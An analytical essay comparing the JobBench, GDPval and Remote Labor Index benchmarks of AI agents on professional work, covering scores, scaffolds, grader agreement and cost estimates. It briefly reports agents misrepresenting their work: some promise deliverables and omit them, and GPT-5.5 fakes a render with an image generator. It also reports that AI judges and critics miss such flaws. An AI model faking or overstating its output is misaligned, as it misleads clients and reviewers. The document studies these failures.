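The scaffold changed some scores considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9 in Claude Code but 30.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI assistants. GPT-5.4 dropped from 38.9 in Codex CLI to 34.6 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in Claude Code (36.7) and OpenClaw (36.6). Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts, made a similar difference. GPT-5.4 gained 7.0 points between the lowest and highest settings tested.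 By comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.4 points higher than Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. A company that buys the newer model but runs it with a weaker scaffold or lower reasoning effort could get worse results than before.

Scaffolds also complicate the comparison between companies. Li and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own scaffolds, whereas the leaderboard results for other companies' models come from OpenCode. The Claude and GPT models tested both ways scored 3 to 6 points lower in OpenCode. That could account for some of the other companies' deficit, but GPT-5.4 still scored 34.6 in OpenCode, far above 19.

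Scores on the easy set were 26 to 31 points higher than on the main set, and GPT-5.4's average running time fell from 16.4 minutes to 6.4. The two sets cover the same occupations, so the difference must come from how the tasks are built. An agent that handles a clean set of files well may do much worse when the sources disagree and some of the evidence is on the web. Because the easy tasks are simpler in several ways, the results don't show which of these difficulties lowers scores the most.

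Running all 65 main tasks cost $44 with GPT-5.5 and $210 with Claude Opus 4.7, or about 68 cents and $3.23 per task. Either amount per task would pay for only a few minutes of a professional's time, so whether an agent saves an employer money on such work depends much more on the time needed to check the result than on the price of the model.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best in arts, design and media (64.2) and worst in management (38.8). WORKBank's respondents were least willing to hand over work in arts, design and media, but JobBench has only five main tasks in that field. These are for producers, reporters and technical writers, and none requires making art.

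Results for single occupations are even weaker evidence. Fourteen of the 35 occupations have only one task in the main set. Reporters are one of these, so their row on Li and colleagues' website is just the score on the Connecticut assignment. GPT-5.4 scored 47%, which matches 28 points out of 60. Given the weights, it must have passed four rubrics and failed four. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 43% on the same task. Its successors Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 33% and 20%, although both clearly beat it on the benchmark as a whole. One task is too little evidence to conclude that Claude became worse at journalism, or that GPT-5.4 can do half of a reporter's fact-checking.

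The same weakness affects Li and colleagues' comparison of each occupation's score with the attention it gets from researchers and start-ups. They used a language model to match 3,516 abstracts of papers about AI agents and 2,283 descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator to the 35 occupations. Occupations in which agents scored lower tended to attract more attention, with a correlation of −0.15 for papers and −0.34 for companies. With 35 occupations, the correlation for papers is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the one for companies is borderline significant. Many of the scores also come from a single task.

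### Higher scores since the spring

The May results give the clearest evidence of progress, because Li and colleagues tested successive versions of Claude Opus in the same scaffold. The table also includes an October score for a Meta model.

| Model | Released | Scaffold | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Claude Code | 21.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Claude Code | 32.3 | Li and colleagues |
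| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Claude Code | 36.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Claude Code | 45.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Not established | 75.3 | Not established |

The leading Claude model's score more than doubled in eleven months. The scaffold stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the models.

By the summer of 2026, Meta had taken the lead on JobBench with Muse Spark 1.1, according to ACTION's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*. Meta released the model on 9 July (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). ACTION, a research institute that helped to fund the benchmark, called leading AI companies' use of its researchers' tests "a strong form of validation". Their use of JobBench shows that they find it useful for comparing and advertising models, but it is not evidence that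 a high score predicts good work in an office, which is what an employer would want validated.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the JobBench team, not Meta, produced the model's score. The team ran the model in OpenCode with Grok 4.3 as the judge, whereas the May results relied on Grok 4.1 Fast. The scores of rival models came from the official leaderboard. Changing the judge could shift scores in either direction, and automated judges have overrated new models on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from whole freelance projects. Small differences between the July score and those from May therefore mean little.

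Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026 and describes them as state of the art on personal and professional tasks (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). A website that tracks benchmark results listed Muse Wonder Full at 75.3 on JobBench that month. This figure is second-hand, and we cannot tell how much of the 29-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 reflects a better model without knowing the scaffold, the judge and who ran the test. A large rise is plausible given the earlier trend.

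If the figure is right, it would correspond to passing roughly 91% to 93% of criteria, again assuming independence. The chance of a flawless package would still be low, because eight rubrics that each pass 75.3% of the time would all pass only about 10% of the time.

Recent scores also call for caution because the JobBench tasks are public. Li and colleagues announced the test on 17 April 2026 and have put the tasks online. Their paper prints the full rubrics for four tasks, including the Connecticut one. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out that month, so there was little opportunity to train them on the published tasks. Developers of later models could have done so, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. There is no evidence that any of them did, but a rising score can't rule it out.

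Training on similar tasks can raise scores too, even if a model never sees the test. Meta acknowledges that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly on unfamiliar work. It compared its models on tasks it had targeted in training and tasks it had not, and reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend of an earlier model would predict. That is encouraging, but Meta chose both groups of tasks. New JobBench assignments, kept private from model developers, would be a stronger test.

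### Whether a low score means substantial errors

Li and colleagues conclude from the May scores that agents "continue to make substantial errors" in professional reasoning. They did not sort the failures by type or seriousness, so a failed rubric may mean an invented figure, a missing note, a label that differs from the answer key or a file that the agent never delivered. Only an invented figure would be sure to alarm an editor. Some of the errors are surely substantial, since even the best agent lost more than half of the points, but the scores don't show how many.

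The researchers also didn't have professionals attempt the tasks under the same rules, so nobody knows what a competent human would score, and it could be well below 100%. In the Connecticut task, one rubric requires the memo to state, for each of the five water systems, the number of lead pipes, the population served and the ratio between the two. The instructions call for using the pipe data but never mention a ratio, and they limit the memo to two pages. A good reporter might put those figures in the workbook and keep the memo for the argument, and would lose 8 points. Without a human score, the 45.9% doesn't show how far agents are from professionals.

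Across all the accepted tasks, 95.4% of the rubrics were passed in at least one trial run. This suggests that few rubrics were beyond the agents of early 2026, and that the difficulty lay in meeting all of them in the same piece of work. But the figure pools different agents and repeated attempts, so one lucky guess or lenient judgment was enough for a rubric to count as passed. An employer gets one agent's attempt at a time, and can't assemble a good memo from the best parts of dozens of runs without knowing which parts are best.

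Li and colleagues say that JobBench should not be used to justify replacing workers or removing human oversight, or to decide whether an AI system can make professional judgments in fields such as law, medicine, finance and engineering. They see a risk that people will misuse its scores as evidence that agents are ready for such work, and recommend that any high-stakes use include validation by experts. They also point out that the tasks are centred on the United States and consist mainly of digital documents. JobBench does not test whether an agent can work with colleagues in real time or keep a project going for months.

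## GDPval, blind comparisons with human professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, provides the human baseline that JobBench lacks, because every comparison includes a professional's own deliverable. At first, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half the comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9%. Graders only compare the two pieces of work, so neither figure is the share of tasks that an agent gets right.

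### How OpenAI built the comparisons

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations with the highest total wages and kept those in which at least 60% of the O\*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This gave them 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations range from lawyers, nurses and software developers to concierges and private detectives.

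Professionals in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, with at least 30 tasks per occupation. They had 14 years of experience on average, and about one applicant in ten was accepted. At least three people reviewed each task. OpenAI published the instructions and reference files for a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the launch results come from that subset.

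In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a manual for booking rooms for new and prospective members. One document lists the steps and another contains the screenshots, and the concierge must turn them into a branded PDF that colleagues can follow. This takes care and some taste in layout, but the concierge doesn't have to find out how the club takes bookings or decide which of two documents to believe.

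The professional who wrote the task also produced the human deliverable. Other professionals from the same occupation then received the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranked them, and explained their choice in writing. A comparison took them more than an hour on average. For the launch, OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The win-or-tie rate is

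(wins + ties) / all comparisons.

The design probably favours the human a little, since the human wrote the request and knows exactly what it means. The comparisons were also not fully blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a machine's style could have marked the work up or down.

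### Win-or-tie rates since the launch

OpenAI reported all the scores in this table, including those of its competitors' models.

| Date of report | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | about 39% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
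| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The December figure appeared in Fortune (2025), and the March figure in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and The Next Web (2026). The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

Some press reports missed that the 47.6% includes ties. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* said the launch chart showed how often the AI "did better than an industry expert". CoinGeek correctly wrote that Claude won or drew. The mistake is easy to repeat because the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate that includes ties, and Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the win rate by default.

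Ties also raise the win-or-tie rate that counts as parity above 50%. If two workers are equally good and graders call a tie in a share t of comparisons, each worker has a win-or-tie rate of (1 + t) / 2. With ties in 10% of comparisons, parity would be 55%, so Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was somewhat further from parity than it looks. Ties matter less for the April result, because graders preferred the human's work to GPT-5.5's in only 15.1% of comparisons. The model must have won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties.

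Small differences between the top scores mean little. If OpenAI still uses 220 tasks, a score near 85% has a standard error of up to about 2.4 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for more demanding work, scored 82.3%, below the standard version.

The rise since September 2025 is far too large to be noise, but some of it may be specific to this kind of task. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. OpenAI presents this as a route to further improvement, but it also means that a developer can raise the score by training for the benchmark, and anyone can download the 220 tasks.

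OpenAI's next two major launches included no GDPval percentage. For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI instead gave a rating on GDPval-AA, another company's version of the test. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave neither a GDPval percentage nor a GDPval-AA rating. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd, since OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by performance at economically valuable work. April's 84.9% therefore appears to be the latest official percentage.

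### Why graders preferred the human's work

Patwardhan and colleagues used a language model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of failure. The table below adds up their detailed labels for the four strongest models at launch. Each figure is a share of all that model's samples, including those that beat the human.

| Type of failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
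|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

All four models failed most often by not following instructions, usually by leaving out content that the task required. Gemini left out a whole deliverable in 7.8% of samples and Grok in 6.0%, sometimes after promising to provide it, whereas Claude and GPT-5 each did so in less than 2%. GPT-5 had more instruction failures than formatting failures, and Claude had fewer instruction failures than GPT-5. These figures, from a later table, don't support the October 2025 version of the paper, in which Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems with instructions.

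These labels leave most of the losses unexplained. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but only about 15% of its samples have a label in the table. In the other losses, the human's work may have been better, or the grader's reason may have been unclear. The low share of factual errors may also be an underestimate, because graders can only cite errors they notice. Unlike a missing slide, a wrong figure in a tidy spreadsheet may take longer to find than the hour or so graders spent on each comparison.

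Appearance seems to have mattered. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so format alone may not explain the gap. But the pattern fits Patwardhan and colleagues' description of Claude as especially good at layout.

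The researchers also tested how much GPT-5 would gain from better presentation. Over half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. When new instructions told the model to convert its files to images and inspect every page, the black squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. These instructions, together with scaffold changes that included choosing the best of four attempts, raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. A higher GDPval score therefore need not mean better professional reasoning, and an employer could get much of this improvement by setting up the same model better.

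### How serious the failures were

Work that loses to that of a professional with many years' experience can still be useful. To find out how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues gave a subset of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts from the same occupations.

The experts rated about 3% catastrophic, another 26% or so unfit for use, and about 48% acceptable but weaker than the human's version. For the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's work was better.

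Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, these shares imply that about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic and about 16% were otherwise unfit for use. This assumes that the subset was typical of the losses and that no winning deliverable contained a catastrophic error, which the researchers didn't check. A nursing plan with a dangerous dose could beat a human nurse's plan if the grader overlooked the dose.

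If GPT-5.5's losses were as severe as GPT-5's, about 0.5% of its deliverables would be catastrophic. But the failures that remain when a model improves may be harder to spot or more harmful, so severity has to be measured again for each model.

### How often graders agree

The 23% also shows how much the result of one comparison depends on the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues measured this by counting a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the human as 0. The agreement between two judgments a and b is then

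1 − |a − b|.

Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure. If they had picked winners at random and never called a tie, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

Individual errors partly cancel over 1,980 comparisons, so the average can be much more dependable than any single judgment. But if most graders share a bias, such as being too impressed by attractive slides, more comparisons won't correct the score.

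OpenAI also built an automated judge based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, both deliverables and a rubric written by experts, then picks the better deliverable. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 points less than the experts agreed with each other. Coin-flipping would give 50% agreement, so the judge's margin above chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

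The automated grader agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers connect this with evidence that language models favour their own output, which makes the grader a poor choice for comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's. The grader has no internet access and can run only Python code, and the team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't score them reliably. OpenAI released it as an experimental service and doesn't treat it as a replacement for expert graders.

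### What a professional saves by trying the agent first

OpenAI said at launch that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. Those figures include only the model's running time and the price of using it (M). Patwardhan and colleagues' formula, M + R + (1 − w) × H, adds the time a professional spends reviewing the result (R) and redoing the task if the model fails (H), weighted by the probability of failure (1 − w).

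On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professional, so its own running time (M) was about 4.5 minutes. Its success rate (w) was 39.0%. The paper defines w as the rate at which the model's work was *better*, but the number almost matches the 38.8% that CoinGeek gives for wins and ties together, so it probably includes ties. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

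The professional saves 44 minutes, or 11%. By the same calculation, the cost falls from $361 to about $307. With GPT-4o, whose success rate was 12.5%, the professional would need about 464 minutes, longer than without the model.

The professional could also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected number of attempts is 1/w, so the expected time is (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5 and almost 15 hours for GPT-4o.

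If GPT-5.5 took as long to run and review as GPT-5, its 84.9% rate of wins and ties would cut the single-attempt time to about 175 minutes. Even with a model that never lost, each task would take 113.5 minutes, nearly all of it for review. Unless people spend less time on review, they can therefore work at most about 3.6 times faster, however good the model gets.

The calculation understates the model's usefulness in some ways. It assumes that the professional redoes the whole task after every loss, although many losing deliverables were usable and others may have needed only small fixes. If the professional redid only the work that experts rated unfit or catastrophic, about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables would count as acceptable, and the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues add that professionals would get quicker at reviewing and would improve their instructions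 after a failed attempt.

Other assumptions make the model look better than it should. The published savings come from multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length, but models did worse on longer tasks. If the tasks that GPT-5 failed took 18% longer than average, redoing them would cancel the entire saving. The task lengths are uncertain because they come from the professionals' estimates. A summary table in the same paper puts the average for the 220 tasks at 9.5 hours, not 404 minutes, and using that longer average would make every model look more useful.

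GPT-5's expected time of 360 minutes is based on a reviewer who catches every deliverable that falls short. If the reviewer caught only 70% of them and never rejected a good one, the expected time would fall to 286 minutes, because the reviewer would redo fewer tasks. The formula counts this as a saving, even though the reviewer would be accepting work that fell short on 18% of all tasks.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. With the same reviewer and no limit on attempts, the expected time drops to 198 minutes, but about 32% of the accepted deliverables fall short. Each new attempt is another chance for the reviewer to accept a bad deliverable, and the process stops as soon as that happens.

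The 70% is only an illustration, and field studies are needed to show what reviewers catch at work. The graders' 109 minutes may also be a poor guide to this, because the graders could compare the model's deliverable with a human's, which makes omissions easier to see. A professional reviewing an agent's work would not usually have a human's version, since having one would remove the reason to use the agent.

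### Why GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% here and 38.9% on JobBench

GPT-5.4's scores on GDPval and JobBench differ partly because GDPval compares an agent's work with a professional's, so flawed work can succeed if the professional's is no better. JobBench instead grades the work against rubrics, and a rubric earns nothing if any of its criteria fails.

Suppose an agent and an experienced reporter both do the Connecticut assignment on lead in drinking water, and both leave out the note on the newer blood-lead threshold. On JobBench, each would lose the 10 points for that rubric. In a blind comparison, the omission would not favor either memo, and the grader might choose the one that was easier to read. The two results for GPT-5.4 are compatible with professionals typically scoring 35% on JobBench, in which case an agent with 38.9% could be better than most of them, but also with professionals typically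 scoring 90%.

The tasks also differ. GDPval's 220 public tasks come with an average of 1.9 reference files, and half have one or none. Experts judged the instructions well specified in 89% of cases. JobBench has almost four files per task, and its main set adds web searches and sources that contradict each other. For example, the golf club's concierge gets an agreed list of steps, while the Connecticut reporter has to work out which figures to trust.

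Both research teams found that such differences matter. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Agents scored 26 to 31 points higher on JobBench's easy set under the same scoring rule. Messier assignments could therefore account for a good part of the 44-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores. The exact share is unknown because a point on one test doesn't correspond to a point on the other.

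GDPval's measure is closer to the choice an employer usually faces, which is between the agent and a human colleague who also forgets things. It would be unreasonable to reject the agent for mistakes the colleague makes just as often. Expert graders can also ignore a trivial omission that would make an agent lose credit for a whole rubric on JobBench.

JobBench's measure is better when work has to meet a standard regardless of how well someone else would have done it. A false figure in a newspaper is still a problem even if a human reporter would have printed it too. A rubric also directs the judge to specific facts, such as the small number of children tested in 2017, that a grader comparing two polished memos could overlook.

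For the Connecticut story, the editor would need the second kind of evidence more. An 83% win-or-tie rate is a good reason to let an agent draft the memo, but it doesn't show that its figures are right.

### GDPval-AA, a ranking of models against each other

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, each model works in the same scaffold, Stirrup, with a web browser and a command line. Blind comparisons between the models' deliverables then produce an Elo rating, a type of score originally developed for chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected score of model A against model B is

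1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A model's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent and about 76% against one rated 200 points lower. Only differences between ratings matter, so the company has to fix one model's rating arbitrarily. In version 2.1, it fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points.

In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three could easily be different. Claude's lead of 266 points over DeepSeek's model corresponds to an expected score of about 82%. This figure compares two AI models, whereas the similar percentages that OpenAI published in the spring compared models with human professionals.

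The leaderboard has no human entry, so a rating of 1866 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a professional. If every model improved by the same amount, the ratings wouldn't change.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rating on version 2 of GDPval-AA doesn't establish how well it would do against professionals. In July, OpenAI reported ratings of 1,748 points for Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5, which means Sol would be expected to score about 81% against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% against professionals in April, so the two results together suggest that Sol would also do very well against them. But the tests used different scaffolds, and preferences don't always carry over from one comparison to another. Graders might prefer Sol to GPT-5.5 for its slides and still prefer a professional to either model for their judgment.

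When graders prefer the human's work in only 15% of comparisons, the original test has little room left to distinguish a good model from a better one. Comparing models directly solves this problem. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated it and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis would have to include professionals' work in the comparisons to show where professionals stand on the new scale.

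## The Remote Labor Index, complete projects judged as a client would

On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether a client would accept an AI agent's work on a freelance project. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 15.8% in July 2026. These rates are far below the scores on GDPval, where agents were already close to professionals in 2025. Remote Labor Index projects are longer than GDPval tasks, and many require animation, 3D models or sound.

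### From freelance jobs to test projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the index from work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). After several rounds of review, and with some additions from elsewhere online, the index contained 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

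Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. In one, a client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours on each project. GDPval's tasks took just under 7 hours. The median price was $200, the average $633 and the total $143,991.

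The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They switched to a single overall judgment. An evaluator reads the brief, examines both deliverables and gives the agent's work one of three grades:

1. it is not as good as the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it;
2. it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it;
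3. it meets the second standard and is better overall.

Up to three evaluators grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. Evaluators forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones, but the scale has no grade for work that is slightly weaker than the professional's and still acceptable. Nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval, another benchmark, were of that kind. Nobody knows how often the Remote Labor Index's evaluators gave such work the lowest grade.

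No one knows how a second freelancer would do on the same projects. The original professional's deliverable counts as a success by definition. It was also selected, because freelancers offered samples of their past work and the researchers discarded any that didn't complete the brief. Another competent animator given the same brief might well score below 100%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but evaluators who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables would agree in 94.2% of cases (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers' other checks are more useful. They re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two of them regraded 50 random cases and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. However, a sample of 50 can only rule out an error rate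 above about 5.8%, which is more than twice the top score at launch.

### Scores up to July 2026

Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, runs the human evaluations and publishes the results. The number of accepted projects in this table is calculated from the published percentages.

| Published | Model | Accepted projects (of 240) | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
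| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals for these rates. With 240 projects, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points for Fable 5 and 1.8 for Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's lead is probably real. The five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, as could the four-project gap between Manus and Opus 4.6.

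Unlike JobBench, the index is mostly private. Mazeika and colleagues released only ten of the 240 projects and planned to score agents on the other 230, though the published percentages match counts out of 240. Even if Fable 5 had passed all ten public projects because it had seen them in training, it would still have passed 28 of the 230 private ones, or 12.2%.

Early reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The difference arose because testing was interrupted. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable it for all customers. The testers had results for only 218 projects by then, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A rate of 16.1%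 corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and it would have fallen to 14.6% if the model had failed all the missing projects.

*US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic was due to restore access on 1 July. By the end of the month, *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) gave the rate as 15.8%, which equals 38 out of 240. The most likely explanation is that the team ran the remaining 22 projects once it regained access, and that Fable 5 passed three of them. Neither organisation appears to have confirmed this.

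These results predate the GPT-6 models and Claude Fable 5.2, and no later ones seem to be public. The closest substitute is the test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The newest agents could still score well above 15.8% on the index, because a model can improve a lot and still fall short of an employer's standard.

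### More time, better tools and a second agent

Better conditions may explain part of the rise since October. At launch, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and one of the main setups stopped them after an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent in the July runs had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor if the task needed one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, because Anthropic charges more for the same amount of text.

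Agents also had a virtual Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, such as Blender for 3D modelling, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI. The testers added a tool to both scaffolds that let the agent take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot to see what happened.

No published result shows how the agents of 2025 would perform under these conditions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the sixfold increase came from better models and how much from a better setup. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives a clearer measure of the difference between models because both had the same scaffold and tools, but Fable 5 also had three times the budget.

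In July, the testers added a second agent as a critic because the first tended to overrate its own output and rarely examined it critically. In 2025, they had instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its own files and make sure they were of good quality, and its work passed on 2.1% of projects. The critic opens the first agent's files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves it or the budget runs out.

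According to the Center for AI Safety, the critic improves the results and lets agents produce better work when more money is spent on them. The center has not published scores with and without the critic, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The critic's approval also doesn't reliably show that a client would approve. The testers set the budgets so that not too many projects would exhaust them, which suggests that most cycles ended because the critic had no more objections. Yet human evaluators rejected 84% of Fable 5's deliverables. Having one agent review another's work may improve it, but an employer still needs a person to decide whether it is good enough.

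Larger budgets also make it less obvious that trying an agent first saves money. If the chance of success doesn't depend on a project's price, a 15.8% chance of completing a $633 project is worth about $100, less than the $150 that Fable 5 was allowed to spend. For Opus 4.8, the chance is worth about $53 and the limit was $50. Actual spending was presumably lower on many projects, so both agents could still save money. But agents may succeed more often on cheap projects. The six that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $1,720 in total, an average of $287. The calculation also leaves out the time spent checking the work.

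### An automated judge that overrated newer models

Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison at launch, and Mazeika and colleagues expected this to increase as agents' mistakes became less obvious. To see whether software could replace the evaluators, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier AI agent. The judge opened the professional's and the tested agent's deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work.

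The testers calibrated the judge on four earlier models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these models' work overall, and the testers adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the judge, with the same threshold, on two models that were not part of the calibration.

| Models | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the judge |
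|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The testers chose the threshold to produce the close match on the earlier models, so that match is not evidence of accuracy. Even a judge that accepts the right number of projects may accept the wrong ones. On the newer models, the judge accepted too many. It accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while humans accepted 15, so humans must have rejected at least 28 of those 43, about two-thirds. For Opus 4.8, humans must have rejected at least 25 of the 45 that the judge accepted. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates, roughly threefold for GPT-5.5 and two-and-a-half-fold for Opus 4.8.

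The judge did much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human evaluators', and it correctly placed the two new models well above the others. A developer could use such a judge to check whether a new version is an improvement, but it is little help to an employer who has to accept or reject a particular deliverable.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to the skills that judging requires. To assess the ring, a judge has to open the 3D model in a suitable program, turn it around, look at how the prongs hold the stone and check that the images show the same object. In July, operating such software was among agents' weakest skills. A judge that can't do it reliably has to rely on what is easy to see. It would miss, for example, that GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake the render of a bathroom whose 3D model was crude. This would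 also explain why the judge went wrong on the newer models in particular, because many of the earlier failures, such as empty files and videos of a few seconds, took no special skill to detect.

The critic may have made the problem worse. If the July agents revised their work until an AI critic stopped objecting, the remaining flaws would mostly have been ones that AI agents overlook, and the judge, also an AI agent, may have missed them too. The earlier models appear to have run without a critic, so the experiment can't separate this effect from improvement in the models themselves.

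Judges based on later models might do better. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks in ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents being judged would also be better at producing convincing work, so testers would need to compare the new judges with human evaluators again.

JobBench's automated judge has an easier task, mostly comparing text with an answer key, so its errors are probably smaller. But the experiment shows that a judge's accuracy on older models is not enough reason to trust its scores for new ones.

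### Longer projects were no harder for agents

The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. It decided not to report time horizons, which describe a model by how long the tasks it can complete take a human, because that method assumes that longer tasks are harder.

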